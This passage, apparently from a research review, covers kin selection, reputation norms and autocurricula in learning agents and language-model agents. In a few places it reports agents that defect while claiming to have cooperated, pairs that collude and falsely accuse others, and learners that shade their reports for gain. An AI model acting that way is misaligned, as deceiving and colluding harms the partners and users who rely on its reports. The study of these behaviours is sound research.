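Take two copies of the one-number policy, for which the expected reward is 5q − p if the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. The copies share their weights, so q always equals p, and each agent in fact gets 4p. There are two ways to calculate the gradient:

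- Holding the partner fixed treats q as a constant, so the gradient is −1, or −c in general.
- Giving credit through both copies means replacing q with p first. The reward is then 5p − p, and the gradient is +4, or b − c in general.

An ordinary policy gradient that rewards each agent for its own payoff follows the first calculation. Suppose p is 0.5. The copies choose separately, so the partner cooperates half the time whatever the agent does. The agent averages 1.5 when it cooperates and 2.5 when it defects, so the update makes defection more likely. But the update changes both copies, so if p falls to 0.4, each agent's average reward falls from 2 to 1.6. Defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating, so p continues to fall until both agents get almost nothing.

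Identical weights therefore don't produce cooperation by themselves. This fits Jha and colleagues' finding that rewarding each agent for its own success undermined cooperation, even though they all used the same weights.

One way to make training favour cooperation is to share the reward, which makes the gradient +4 even if each update holds the partner fixed. Another is to change the weights of both copies before testing them, as an evolution strategy can do. Suppose both copies start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. If both change to 0.6, they average a reward of 2.4 each, and if both change to 0.4, they average 1.6, so the method moves towards cooperation. But if only one copy changes and its partner stays at 0.5, the changed copy averages 1.9 at 0.6 and 2.1 at 0.4, so the same method moves towards defection.

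Biologists calculate selection in a similar way. In the model by dos Santos and West, the pressure on a trait is the effect of an individual's own behaviour on its fitness, plus relatedness times the effect of the group's behaviour. For a pair playing the donation game, this becomes

−1 + 5r.

Setting relatedness (r) to 0 gives the gradient that holds the partner fixed, and setting it to 1 gives the gradient that passes through both copies. In nature, nobody has to choose between these, because if clones that help each other have more offspring than clones that don't, the helpful genes become more common. Two agents that share one set of weights aren't competing against another set, so their designer has to include the effect on the partner in the update.

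The statistical definition of relatedness also explains why identical weights aren't enough. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* defines relatedness as the covariance between two siblings' cooperativeness divided by the variance. For single moves, this is how much more likely the partner is to cooperate when the agent cooperates than when it defects. It is zero for two copies that draw their actions separately. If they used the same random draw, they would always make the same move, so cooperating would bring a reward of 4 and defecting 0, and even the ordinary update would train them to cooperate. In practice, copies usually receive different inputs and draw their actions separately.

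Agents with the same weights can behave differently. Rosseau and colleagues describe the common practice of giving each agent an identifier, which lets one network learn a different policy for each agent. In Abrantes and colleagues' second environment, where agents had 32 genes and two parents, every agent ran on the same network, but their kinship could still range from 0 to 1 because it depended on their genetic labels and not on their weights.

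### Help that evolved without a reward

Networks that reproduce can have relatedness in the biological sense. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated foraging robots in groups of eight. Each robot's 33 genes set the connection weights of its neural network. A robot that pushed food to the right wall could keep the reward or split it equally among the other seven, keeping none for itself. Its chance of reproducing depended on the food it kept and the shares it received, so sharing always lowered its own chance.

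The researchers controlled relatedness by cloning. In a group with seven clones and one outsider, each clone is genetically identical to six of its seven companions and the outsider to none, so average relatedness (r) is 6/8, or 0.75. They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b, and ran 20 populations for 500 generations with each combination. Sharing became common when r was above c/b and rare when it was below. When the two were equal, populations drifted, and on average the robots shared about half of their food.

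This is a much stronger test than one with an inclusive reward because no robot's score included a reward for altruism. The rule also held even though many mutations had large effects and genes influenced one another, which breaks some of the assumptions behind simple versions of it. The robots couldn't recognise clones or remember past encounters, but sharing with the whole group worked if the group contained enough clones.

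In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) went further and removed the score. They placed 2,000 agents with random network weights on a grid where plants kept growing back. An agent loses energy as it acts, gains it by eating and dies if it runs out. With enough energy it can produce one offspring, which gets a slightly altered copy of the parent's weights. Agents don't learn during their lives, and the world never resets.

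An agent can also feed a neighbour by giving it as much energy as one plant provides. The recipient gains exactly what the feeder loses, so feeding can only help a lineage if the energy is worth more to the recipient. The researchers made this more likely by making infancy harder. Depending on the simulation, infants got less energy from plants, often failed to eat, or often failed to move. The researchers ran 20 simulations for each setting.

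Agents evolved to feed infants, and they did so more where being fed lengthened infants' lives the most. They also directed more of their feeding to their own offspring there than chance encounters would explain. The measured benefit accounted for about 25 per cent of the variation in the log of the amount of feeding and 12 per cent of the variation in how selective it was. These effects are moderate, and the measure of benefit is imperfect, since fed infants may have lived longer partly because they were born where food was plentiful and their parents had energy to spare.

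The agents could see which neighbours were their own offspring. When Taylor-Davies and colleagues removed this information, the relationship between benefit and feeding weakened. It weakened considerably more when they kept the information but moved each newborn to a random location. They conclude that limited dispersal mattered more than kin recognition. That is probably right for this world, but moving newborns also takes away most parents' opportunity to feed them, which makes recognising them useless.

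The researchers built in the feeding action and the offspring marker, but no incentive to use them. When infants struggled to survive alone, lineages that didn't feed their young were more likely to die out. This is the closest parallel to kinship in animals, though it arose through reproduction and death rather than gradient training.

### When kinship makes memory unnecessary

McNally and colleagues suspect that high relatedness hinders the evolution of intelligence. They connect this to an earlier suggestion that the most cooperative species tend to have either very limited cognition, like microbes and social insects, or exceptional intelligence, like humans. Kinship helps to explain cooperation in the species with limited cognition. McNally and colleagues argue that reciprocity and partner choice seem to have been important in the highly intelligent species, and that remembering how others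 behaved is useful for both.

Their own simulations didn't vary relatedness, but the donation game shows how the argument works. Suppose games last ten rounds on average, and a few cooperators appear in a population of defectors. Relatives tend to share a strategy, so let a cooperator meet its own kind with probability r and a defector otherwise. Total payoffs per game are then:

| r | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Advantage of tit-for-tat |
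|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | −5 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 19.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Defectors get about zero, because they almost always meet each other. Tit-for-tat can spread if relatedness (r) is above about 0.024, while unconditional cooperation needs r above 0.2. A little relatedness therefore helps strategies that need memory. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, likewise found that a small amount of reciprocity greatly lowers the relatedness that cooperation needs. *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* reports that repeated games with a small amount of assortment favour high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies.

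Relatedness (r) holds back the evolution of intelligence only at higher levels. The advantage of remembering a partner's last move shrinks as r rises, and when r is above 0.2, animals that cooperate without any memory can drive out defectors on their own. Once the defectors are gone, a brain that keeps track of partners uses energy without any benefit.

High relatedness weakens selection for judging partners' intentions, but it could favour other kinds of intelligence by strengthening selection for skills that benefit the group. In dos Santos and West's model, if cognition adds 6 to what an individual produces for a group of ten, the gain counts as 0.6 for that individual when the others are strangers, about 1.7 when relatedness (r) is 0.2, and 6 when the others are all clones.

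Recognising relatives can also require intelligence. Suppose helping gives the partner 5 units of fitness and takes 1 from the helper. If half of an animal's partners have a relatedness (r) of 0.5 and the rest are strangers, helping a relative is worth 5 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and helping a stranger is worth −1. Helping everybody averages 0.25 per encounter, while helping only relatives averages 0.75. If all partners were equally related, the animal would gain nothing by telling them apart.

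Agents trained on one shared reward are like a population of clones, at least in what they are rewarded for. Cooperating in the donation game raises their common reward by 4 whether or not the partner cooperates, so training gives them no reason to notice who cheats. They might still need memory to coordinate or to learn which teammate is good at a task. But if such an agent later meets an outsider that always defects, it may well keep cooperating and lose 1 every round. A language model could retain some wariness from human text, though shared-reward training wouldn't reinforce it.

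A smaller weight on the partner's payoff would leave more reason to be careful. Suppose an agent's reward includes h times its partner's payoff, and cooperating makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round by an amount s. Cooperating once then changes the agent's discounted reward by

5h − 1 + γs(5 − h).

With gamma at 0.9, raising h from zero to 0.1 lowers the s needed for cooperation from about 0.22 to about 0.11, but the agent still does better by defecting against a partner that never responds. If h is above c/b, which is 0.2 here, the agent does better by cooperating even with that partner. A designer who wants cooperative agents that still notice cheats could therefore keep h below c/b. A weight that low wouldn't be enough alone, because s starts close to zero in untrained agents.

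## Does reputation make learning agents cooperate?

Reputation can make cooperation stable among learning agents, but they often fail to reach it unless a designer supplies much of the reputation system. Even strangers who meet only once may cooperate through indirect reciprocity, because a good reputation brings help from others. Kin can cooperate without reputation because they can help each other without getting anything back, and partners who keep meeting can do so because they can reward or punish each other.

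### When refusing to help is justified

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed how a simple reputation system could sustain cooperation. Under a norm called image scoring, players earn a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting. Players using the discriminator strategy cooperate with partners who have good reputations and defect against those with bad ones.

Image scoring lowers a player's reputation for refusing to help anyone, even a cheat. A discriminator who refuses to help a cheat therefore gets a bad reputation, so the next discriminator refuses to help that player and gets a bad reputation too. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) calls this the scoring dilemma and notes that it ends with everyone defecting.

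Suppose everyone is a discriminator, each player has one chance to help in every round, and 1 per cent of attempts to help fail by accident. A player ends the round with a good reputation only if the recipient was good and the attempt succeeded. The share of good players therefore shrinks by 1 per cent a round, halves in about 69 rounds and never recovers.

The remedy is to consider the recipient's reputation as well. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, set out four common norms, which give a player the following reputations:

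| Norm | Helps a good player | Refuses a good player | Helps a bad player | Refuses a bad player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under stern judging, the same accidents leave only about 1 per cent of players with a bad reputation at any time. A discriminator can refuse to help a bad player without harming its own reputation, and a player who made a mistake can regain a good reputation by helping a good player.

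Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for every norm that works this well. Each norm could depend on the donor's action and both players' reputations, which requires eight judgments of good or bad. A strategy requires four more choices, one for each pair of reputations, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. According to *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), only eight are both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative in the donation game. Biologists call them the leading eight, and their norms include stern judging and simple standing.

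*Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023) lists what the eight norms have in common. Helping a good player always earns a good reputation, even for someone who was bad before, and refusing to help a good player always earns a bad one. A good player who refuses to help a bad one stays good. These rules determine five of the eight judgments, and each of the other three can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms.

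### What an agent has to know

Judging others like this takes more information than direct reciprocity. In a group of 44, an animal that reciprocates directly has to remember how 43 others treated it. To work out everyone's reputation for itself, it would also have to follow what happens among those 43, who form 903 pairs. When it sees one of them refuse to help another, it needs to know whether the one refused had a bad reputation. All of the leading eight require this information, and six also require the donor's earlier reputation.

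Under these norms, observers use the recipient's reputation as a proxy for the donor's reason. This can mislead them, because a player who never helps anyone seems justified whenever the recipient is bad. An observer who understood intentions could judge better, so indirect reciprocity might reward theory of mind as well as memory. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* proposes a less demanding norm, under which observers use image scoring if the recipient is good and otherwise make no judgment.

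Observers may also disagree about a recipient's reputation. They will then judge a donor's refusal to help that recipient differently, and so disagree about the donor too. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) cites earlier work showing that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if individuals' opinions are statistically independent.

A shared public record of reputations solves the problem of disagreement and removes most of the mental work, because an agent only has to look up its partner's rating, however large the population is. Agents therefore have less reason to develop memory and social judgment if a platform rates partners for them.

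### When discriminating is stable

Geng and colleagues applied their stability test for learners to a population in which every agent has a good or bad reputation. An agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q, and otherwise treats the partner as good. Under image scoring, defecting against a good partner saves an agent 1 now. In the next encounter, its new partner sees the bad reputation with probability q and withholds a benefit of 5. Cooperating with good partners is therefore stable if

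5γq > 1,

or in general if γq is above c/b. With gamma at 0.9, q has to be above about 0.22. In a simulation with 100 agents, q at 0.9 and gamma at 0.999, Q-learners that initially favoured defection learned to discriminate.

Much of this system came from outside the agents. The researchers chose the norm, and a program recorded every action correctly. They also made each agent defect against any partner it saw as bad, so the agents only had to learn how to treat good ones.

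Without that last restriction, discriminating would not be stable under image scoring. Helping earns a good reputation whether the partner is good or bad, so if γq is above c/b, an agent does better by helping both. Once everyone helps everyone, a bad reputation brings no penalty, and defecting again gives a higher payoff than helping. Tit-for-tat fails the learners' test for the same reason.

The leading eight avoid this problem because a good agent that refuses to help a bad partner saves 1 and keeps its good reputation. Geng and colleagues found that all eight are stable if gamma is above c/b and agents almost always see reputations. In their simulations, agents that began by defecting could reach each of the eight, but the researchers supplied the norm.

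### Learners that ignore reputation

Always defecting remains stable even under a good norm, and learners can keep defecting. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten Q-learners under stern judging, with almost no errors in the records. When the benefit of cooperation (b) was five times its cost (c), the agents cooperated barely more than under a norm that gave everyone a bad reputation whatever they did. When b was ten times c, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent. Evolutionary models of a similar population predict 70 to 75 per cent even at the lower benefit.

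Gamma was 0.99, far above the 0.2 that Geng and colleagues' condition requires, so these agents failed to find a strategy that should have been stable. Anastassacos and colleagues point out that agents behave erratically early in training, when an agent's reputation is a poor predictor of how it will act. Each agent also learns as if the others' strategies were fixed. Geng and colleagues' agents may have avoided defection because they explored less over time and took larger learning steps. The agents in the earlier study chose at random 10 per cent of the time throughout. Neither study tested this explanation.

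Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with fixed discriminators. With two of these among the ten agents, the other eight reliably learned to cooperate. A short calculation suggests why two were enough. If a learner helps a good partner, it loses 1, and its good reputation brings 5 in the next encounter if it then meets a discriminator. Two of its nine possible partners are discriminators, so the expected gain is

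0.99 × 5 × 2/9 = 1.1,

which is just more than the 1 it gave up. With only one discriminator the gain would be 0.55, and defecting would still be better.

The researchers also tried an introspection bonus, which adds to an agent's reward the payoff its strategy would get against itself. If that payoff has weight w and the real payoff has weight 1 − w, cooperating changes the combined reward by

4w − (1 − w) = 5w − 1.

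This is the formula for helping a relative, with w in place of r. A large enough bonus makes cooperating worthwhile even if nobody tracks reputations, so we learn little about reputation itself from the bonus's success.

Even with the bonus, cooperation reached no more than 75 per cent, because the labels meant nothing to the agents at first. Some learned to help partners labelled 1 and refuse those labelled 0, while others learned the reverse. Either convention works if everybody follows it, but not if the agents are split between them. Fixed discriminators prevented this confusion by showing the learners which label to reward. With the bonus, cooperation reached at least 90 per cent when as few as 5 per cent of the population were discriminators.

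The agents cooperated much less when they also had to assign the reputations. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent judged both players by a norm it was learning, and it got no reward for judging well. Without help, the agents all defected. Making half of the population fixed discriminators raised cooperation among the learners to only 30 per cent, and adding the introspection bonus raised it to 80 per cent. With both changes, the learners usually settled on image scoring as their norm.

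### Tracing the effects of a good name

Learning to cooperate through reputation is difficult partly because the rewards are indirect. An agent that helps someone gets nothing back until an observer has reported it and a third agent has read the report. Meanwhile, its partners' reputations also change, which affects how others treat them. This makes it especially hard for ordinary reinforcement learning to link the reward to the original action.

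The agent in *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) watches how other agents act and what they report, and trains a small model of each one. It then replays past sequences of encounters with these models in place of the real agents. Because the models are differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in its policy would affect its reward through the other agents' reactions.

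In the simplest case, giving a little more changes the agent's reward at a rate of

−c + b × (effect on the report) × (effect of the report on its reputation) × (effect of its reputation on the next gift).

If the three effects are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, with b = 5 and c = 1, this comes to −1 + 1.8 = 0.8, so the agent learns to give more. The full method also adds the effects along every longer path.

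In one test, the learner faced an agent that always defected and another that gave more when both players had good reputations. The learner earned about 99 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought, while learners trained with other methods ended up giving almost nothing to anyone. When each pair could meet only once, so that reputation was the only reason to cooperate, the figure fell to 79 per cent. The learner still chose whom to help, but it came to report the same thing about others regardless of what they had done.

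This shows that an agent can learn to fit into a community that already has a norm, but not how a norm could begin, because only one agent was learning and the rest followed fixed rules. The agent also chose its reports to increase its own reward, so it had reason to praise even an undeserving partner if a better reputation would make that partner more generous.

### Learning the norm as well

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the norm too. Each of their ten agents keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. One network updates the scores from neighbours' opinions, a second updates them after a direct encounter, and a third uses them to choose an action. Reward trains all three networks, because each training step works backwards from the action to the scores it relied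 on, so an agent learns to score others in whatever way helps it choose rewarding actions.

All the agents started without a norm and learned together. They cooperated more than agents trained by a standard policy gradient method, which ended up defecting in the comparison where b was five times c. They cooperated most in networks where a few agents have many connections. The improvement was moderate in a coin-collecting grid-world game.

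Song and colleagues say their agents learn entirely from the environment's rewards, but training also pulls each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores. This probably helps the agents agree on a norm, which Anastassacos and colleagues' agents couldn't do on their own.

The norms that emerged did not resemble the leading eight. When every agent was connected to every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with and cooperate with those they had recently defected against, which looks more like taking turns than judging character. Some of the cooperation may have come from direct reciprocity, since partners could meet again and agents remembered their last two encounters with each one. Removing gossip lowered cooperation considerably but didn't end it, whereas cooperation never developed without direct experience.

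### How far gossip travels

Wu studied how the spread of gossip affects learning. Agents use a fixed rule to form opinions of the agents they can see, then average their opinions with those of everyone within a set distance. If one agent in a group of four has seen a defection and rates the defector −1, while the other three have no opinion and start at zero, all four end up at −0.25. Gossip informs agents who saw nothing, but it also makes the witness's opinion of the defector less negative.

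Wu used a prisoner's dilemma with changing groups, and a game in which agents pick apples that stop growing back if too few remain. How far gossip spread affected cooperation in both games. In the apple game, spreading reputations also led to higher rewards and less conflict. But an agent's reputation directly changed its reward, so an agent could benefit from cooperating regardless of how others treated it.

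Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, also put reputation into the reward. Each of their 10,000 agents plays a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. When the neighbours have good reputations, an agent's reward depends more on their payoffs and less on its own. All the agents could end up cooperating when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator was up to 42 per cent higher than the payoff for mutual cooperation. At about 47 per cent, some populations mostly cooperated and others defected completely. Above that, every population defected. Reputation resembles the similarity weight in an inclusive reward, except that it changes with the neighbours' behaviour.

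Language models don't have to invent the meaning of good and bad, because human text is full of praise and blame. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told language-model agents to maximise their own long-term payoff in a donation game where no pair meets twice. In one version, recipients could post a public message about how the donor had treated them, in one of five tones. The researchers showed mathematically that cooperation can be an equilibrium with these messages if gamma is at least c/b and the game has no known end. Without them, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. The agents cooperated at the following rates:

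| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The researchers ran each condition only five times, and the results for the last three models varied a lot between runs. The overall effect is still large. It comes from what the models had learned about reputation in earlier training, since nobody trained them in this game.

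When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with an unexplained 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents had the same problem with their labels, and ordinary language largely solves it.

### False reports

Gossip is useful only if enough of it is true. In Számadó and colleagues' simulations, false information ended cooperation. Zhu and colleagues tested a milder attack, in which two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. The ordinary agents compared the public messages with their own experience and gave less weight to accusations that didn't match it.

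In another test, donors could lie about their own behaviour. Agents running on strong reasoning models mostly stayed honest and kept cooperating, while some agents on weaker models defected, claimed to have cooperated and earned less in the long run.

These results are encouraging, but two liars are much easier to spot than a large group, and the agents had not been trained to lie well. An agent trained like the one in Lin and colleagues' study could learn which false reports others believe, and a dishonest developer could run hundreds of copies that all vouch for one another.

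### Cooperation that treats groups unequally

A reputation system can produce a lot of cooperation and still be unfair. Smit and Santos divided a population into a majority and a minority, and let agents consider both a partner's reputation and whether the partner belonged to their own group. The norm for judging behavior could also depend on whether the two players belonged to the same group. For example, observers might use stern judging if they did and the more lenient simple standing if they didn't. Each case has its own four-part norm, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations.

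Some of these norms led to fair cooperation, while others sustained cooperation that favoured one group. If the majority defected, the minority couldn't keep up cooperation even among its own members, but a defecting minority didn't have the same effect on the majority. Group size probably explains part of this difference. If only one partner in ten will reward a good reputation, a benefit of 5 is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than the 1 an agent gives up by helping.

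Q-learners reached fair cooperation under fewer norms than the stability analysis suggested. When the benefit of cooperation was low, they also needed some cooperative agents at the start. Smit and Santos mention evidence of similar unfairness among people on Airbnb, where hosts and guests see each other's ratings and pictures. Guests with distinctly African American names had a 12 per cent lower acceptance rate.

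AI agents could form groups by developer or model family. If agents more readily trusted others built on the same model, a widely used model could have an advantage unrelated to how well it behaves. This is conjecture because the groups in Smit and Santos's study were abstract.

### Names, copies and updates

All of these systems assume that a reputation stays with the agent that earned it. This is reasonable for animals, which can't change bodies, but a deployed agent can change its name, share its name with other agents, or suddenly change its behaviour. The claims about the resulting problems are arguments based on the donation game, not experimental findings.

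An agent that can get a new name for free can defect and leave its bad reputation behind. In Geng and colleagues' model, agents assume that an unknown partner is good. A defector with a new name for every encounter would therefore get a payoff of 5 each time it met a cooperator, while cooperators get only 4 from one another. Charging more than 1 for each new name would remove this advantage.

Agents could instead treat newcomers as bad until they have helped someone. A defector would then gain nothing by changing its name, but an honest newcomer would miss a benefit of 5 in its first encounter. That loss hardly matters to an agent that will have a hundred encounters, but one created for a single short job may not last long enough to benefit from a good reputation.

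Reputation can also fail when copies of an agent share a name, because each copy bears only a small part of the harm its defection causes. Suppose 1,000 copies share a name, and partners cooperate with a probability equal to the share of copies that cooperated in their last encounter. A copy that defects saves 1 and lowers that probability by 0.001. Each copy, including the defector, then loses an average of 0.005 in its next encounter, for a total loss of 5. If the developer trains each copy on its own reward, the copies will learn to defect and ruin their shared reputation. Training them on their total reward would count the full loss of 5, which outweighs the 1 saved.

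A shared name can help predict how an agent's copies will behave if they all behave alike. But copies often work for different users with different instructions. If one user tells a copy to honour every agreement and another tells a copy to do whatever it can get away with, the rating the two copies share would describe neither accurately.

Updating an agent can make an accurate record of its behaviour misleading. Suppose an agent cooperated in 95 of its first 100 encounters, and others cooperate with any agent whose overall cooperation rate is at least 70 per cent. If an update makes it defect every time, its rate won't drop below 70 per cent until it has defected 36 more times. Starting a new record after every update would prevent this, but a developer could then erase a bad record by making a trivial change. Giving recent encounters more weight would reveal the new behaviour sooner, but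 a single accident or false report would then do more damage to the reputation of an agent that hadn't changed.

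## Does social interaction make trained agents more capable?

Training against opponents that keep improving has made agents far better at particular games. There is much less evidence that interacting with other agents makes an agent more capable in general. Groups of language models sometimes do better than the same number of models working separately, but this can happen without any individual model getting better at solving problems.

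### A curriculum that agents create for each other

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues imagine Go with only one player, who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a learner who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns this into a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

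Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent that learns alone can become only as clever as its environment requires, so researchers have to keep building harder environments by hand. When several agents learn together, each one's improvement gives the others a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum.

They treat Humphrey's ratchet as an example from evolution, in which cleverer companions select for a greater ability to manipulate them. They also argue that cooperation can produce an autocurriculum. Suppose the users of a fishery agree to punish anyone who takes too much. The agreement solves one social dilemma but creates another, because each user would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. If the group solves the second dilemma by hiring guards, it then has to monitor the guards.

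*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about data. A model trained on a fixed collection of text or images can learn only the relationships in that collection. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, but once it settles into a routine it keeps seeing the same things, unless other agents disturb that routine. The paper uses the social brain hypothesis to explain how such disturbances might continue. Under this hypothesis, lasting relationships make reciprocity worthwhile, which rewards subtle cheating, then detecting cheats, and then evading detection.

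An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns to beat its opponent's latest move returns to its first move after three changes. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles because culture gave them an exceptionally long memory. Designers of game-playing agents get a similar effect by keeping older policies as opponents in a league. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that multi-agent algorithms still fail to produce innovations that keep building on one another. Both papers are research proposals, so the evidence must come from experiments.

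### Hide-and-seek

In the best-known experiment on autocurricula, published in 2019 by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, small teams of hiders and seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders were rewarded when all of them were out of sight and penalized when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. The agents received no reward for using objects.

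Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six phases:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders built shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place.
3. The seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. The hiders took the ramps away or locked them before the seekers could move.
5. The seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelter, which the physics of the simulation happened to allow.
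6. The hiders locked every box before the seekers could reach it.

Each phase gave the losing team a reason to learn something new, as the theory predicts. To test whether the agents had learned anything useful for other tasks, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five tasks involving memory, counting and building. They compared the agents with networks trained from scratch and networks first trained to seek novelty. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored higher on three of the five tasks, but not by much. Learning to block seekers with boxes evidently did not give them an understanding of construction that they could easily apply elsewhere.

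All the hiders shared a reward, as did all the seekers, and the two teams' interests were completely opposed. This is typical of the clearest successes of self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Leibo and colleagues' examples are backgammon, Go, chess, simulated sumo wrestling and a team game of capture-the-flag. In each game, the agents' interests are either identical or opposed, so no agent has to decide how far to trust a partner that could gain by cheating. These results support the version of the social intelligence hypothesis that is about outwitting rivals, but provide little evidence about managing bonds or cooperating in a social dilemma.

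Self-play works well in such games partly because it supplies opponents of the right strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters never wins and so gets no reward to learn from, but a beginner can sometimes beat a copy of itself. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out, however, that two rivals eventually stop learning anything new from each other. As the players get better, fewer strategies remain competitive, and the remaining ones tend to beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

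The board game Diplomacy is a partial exception, because players form alliances and can betray their allies. An AI system reached human-level play by combining strategic reasoning with a language model that negotiated. However, the language model may have learned much of its negotiating skill from human text.

### Conversations inside one model

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, so they expect the next growth in machine intelligence to come from societies of agents. Language let people accumulate knowledge across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding the accounts' role in the economy.

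Their main evidence from AI is *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a study by an overlapping team. The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same base models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Another language model judged whether each text contained features of conversation, such as asking and answering questions or reconciling conflicting views. After the researchers controlled for length, DeepSeek-R1's texts contained this kind of question and answer about 35 percentage points more often than those of its ordinary counterpart.

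Kim and colleagues also tested whether the conversational style improved reasoning. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models only for correct answers and formatting, yet self-questioning became more common in the models' output.

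Strengthening the feature caused a large increase in accuracy, but it also made the model check its work much more often. An expression of surprise may help because it prompts a model to look for a mistake, whether or not the text sounds like several people talking. Strengthening other conversational features, chosen at random, helped much less, raising accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening random non-conversational features did.

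These experiments also involve only one agent. It presumably learned from human text how people argue, then learned to use this skill because it was rewarded for correct answers. The study is good evidence that reasoning can benefit from resembling a discussion, but it gives little support to the idea that more capable AI must come from groups of agents.

### What a swarm learned

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained groups of agents, which they call swarms. In their number-sorting task, swarms of four agents that shared a reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for swarms whose members each received their own reward and 35 per cent for swarms trained to imitate successful teams. The differences are large, but each agent held a number that the others needed, so none could have succeeded alone. The result shows that agents can learn to share information,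 but it doesn't show that a group can outperform a capable individual with the same information.

A second task allows that comparison. Each agent explored its own copy of a maze with 391 rooms. Twenty-seven routes ended in a terminal room, and one of these rooms was the exit. The agents could message one another, and the team succeeded if any of them reached the exit. A single agent could also solve the maze, but it usually ran out of tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) before it could search everywhere.

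Adding agents to a search helps even if they ignore each other. Suppose each agent has time to check nine of the 27 terminal rooms, so that one agent finds the exit a third of the time. Three agents that choose their rooms independently and at random find it with probability

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70.

If they instead divide the 27 rooms among themselves, they always find it. The group's success rate rises from 70 to 100 per cent, although no agent has become better at exploring.

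Jha, Faria and colleagues therefore compared their swarms with the same number of agents trained to work alone, counting a success if any one of them reached the exit. This is called best-of-N. Both kinds of agent had the same number of attempts in training and the same token limit. The differences in success were as follows:

| Number of agents | Swarm compared with independent agents, in percentage points |
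|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0 |

The gain with six agents remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the gain with four did not. With eight or more, independent agents almost always found the exit, so there was little room for improvement.

The first row is the best evidence on whether teamwork improved individual agents, and it shows no sign of improvement. An agent trained in a swarm explored less well by itself than an agent trained alone. This is partly because the swarm-trained agent had never worked without teammates during reinforcement learning. The result also resembles the brain model in which partners' skills make it less worthwhile to develop one's own.

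The swarm was better at dividing the work. Its members sent each other messages about which branch they were taking and which branches were dead ends. They overlapped about half as much as teams trained without messages and succeeded 19 percentage points more often. But messages could also spread mistakes. In about a third of the swarm's failures during training, an agent had read a false report that the branch containing the exit was a dead end.

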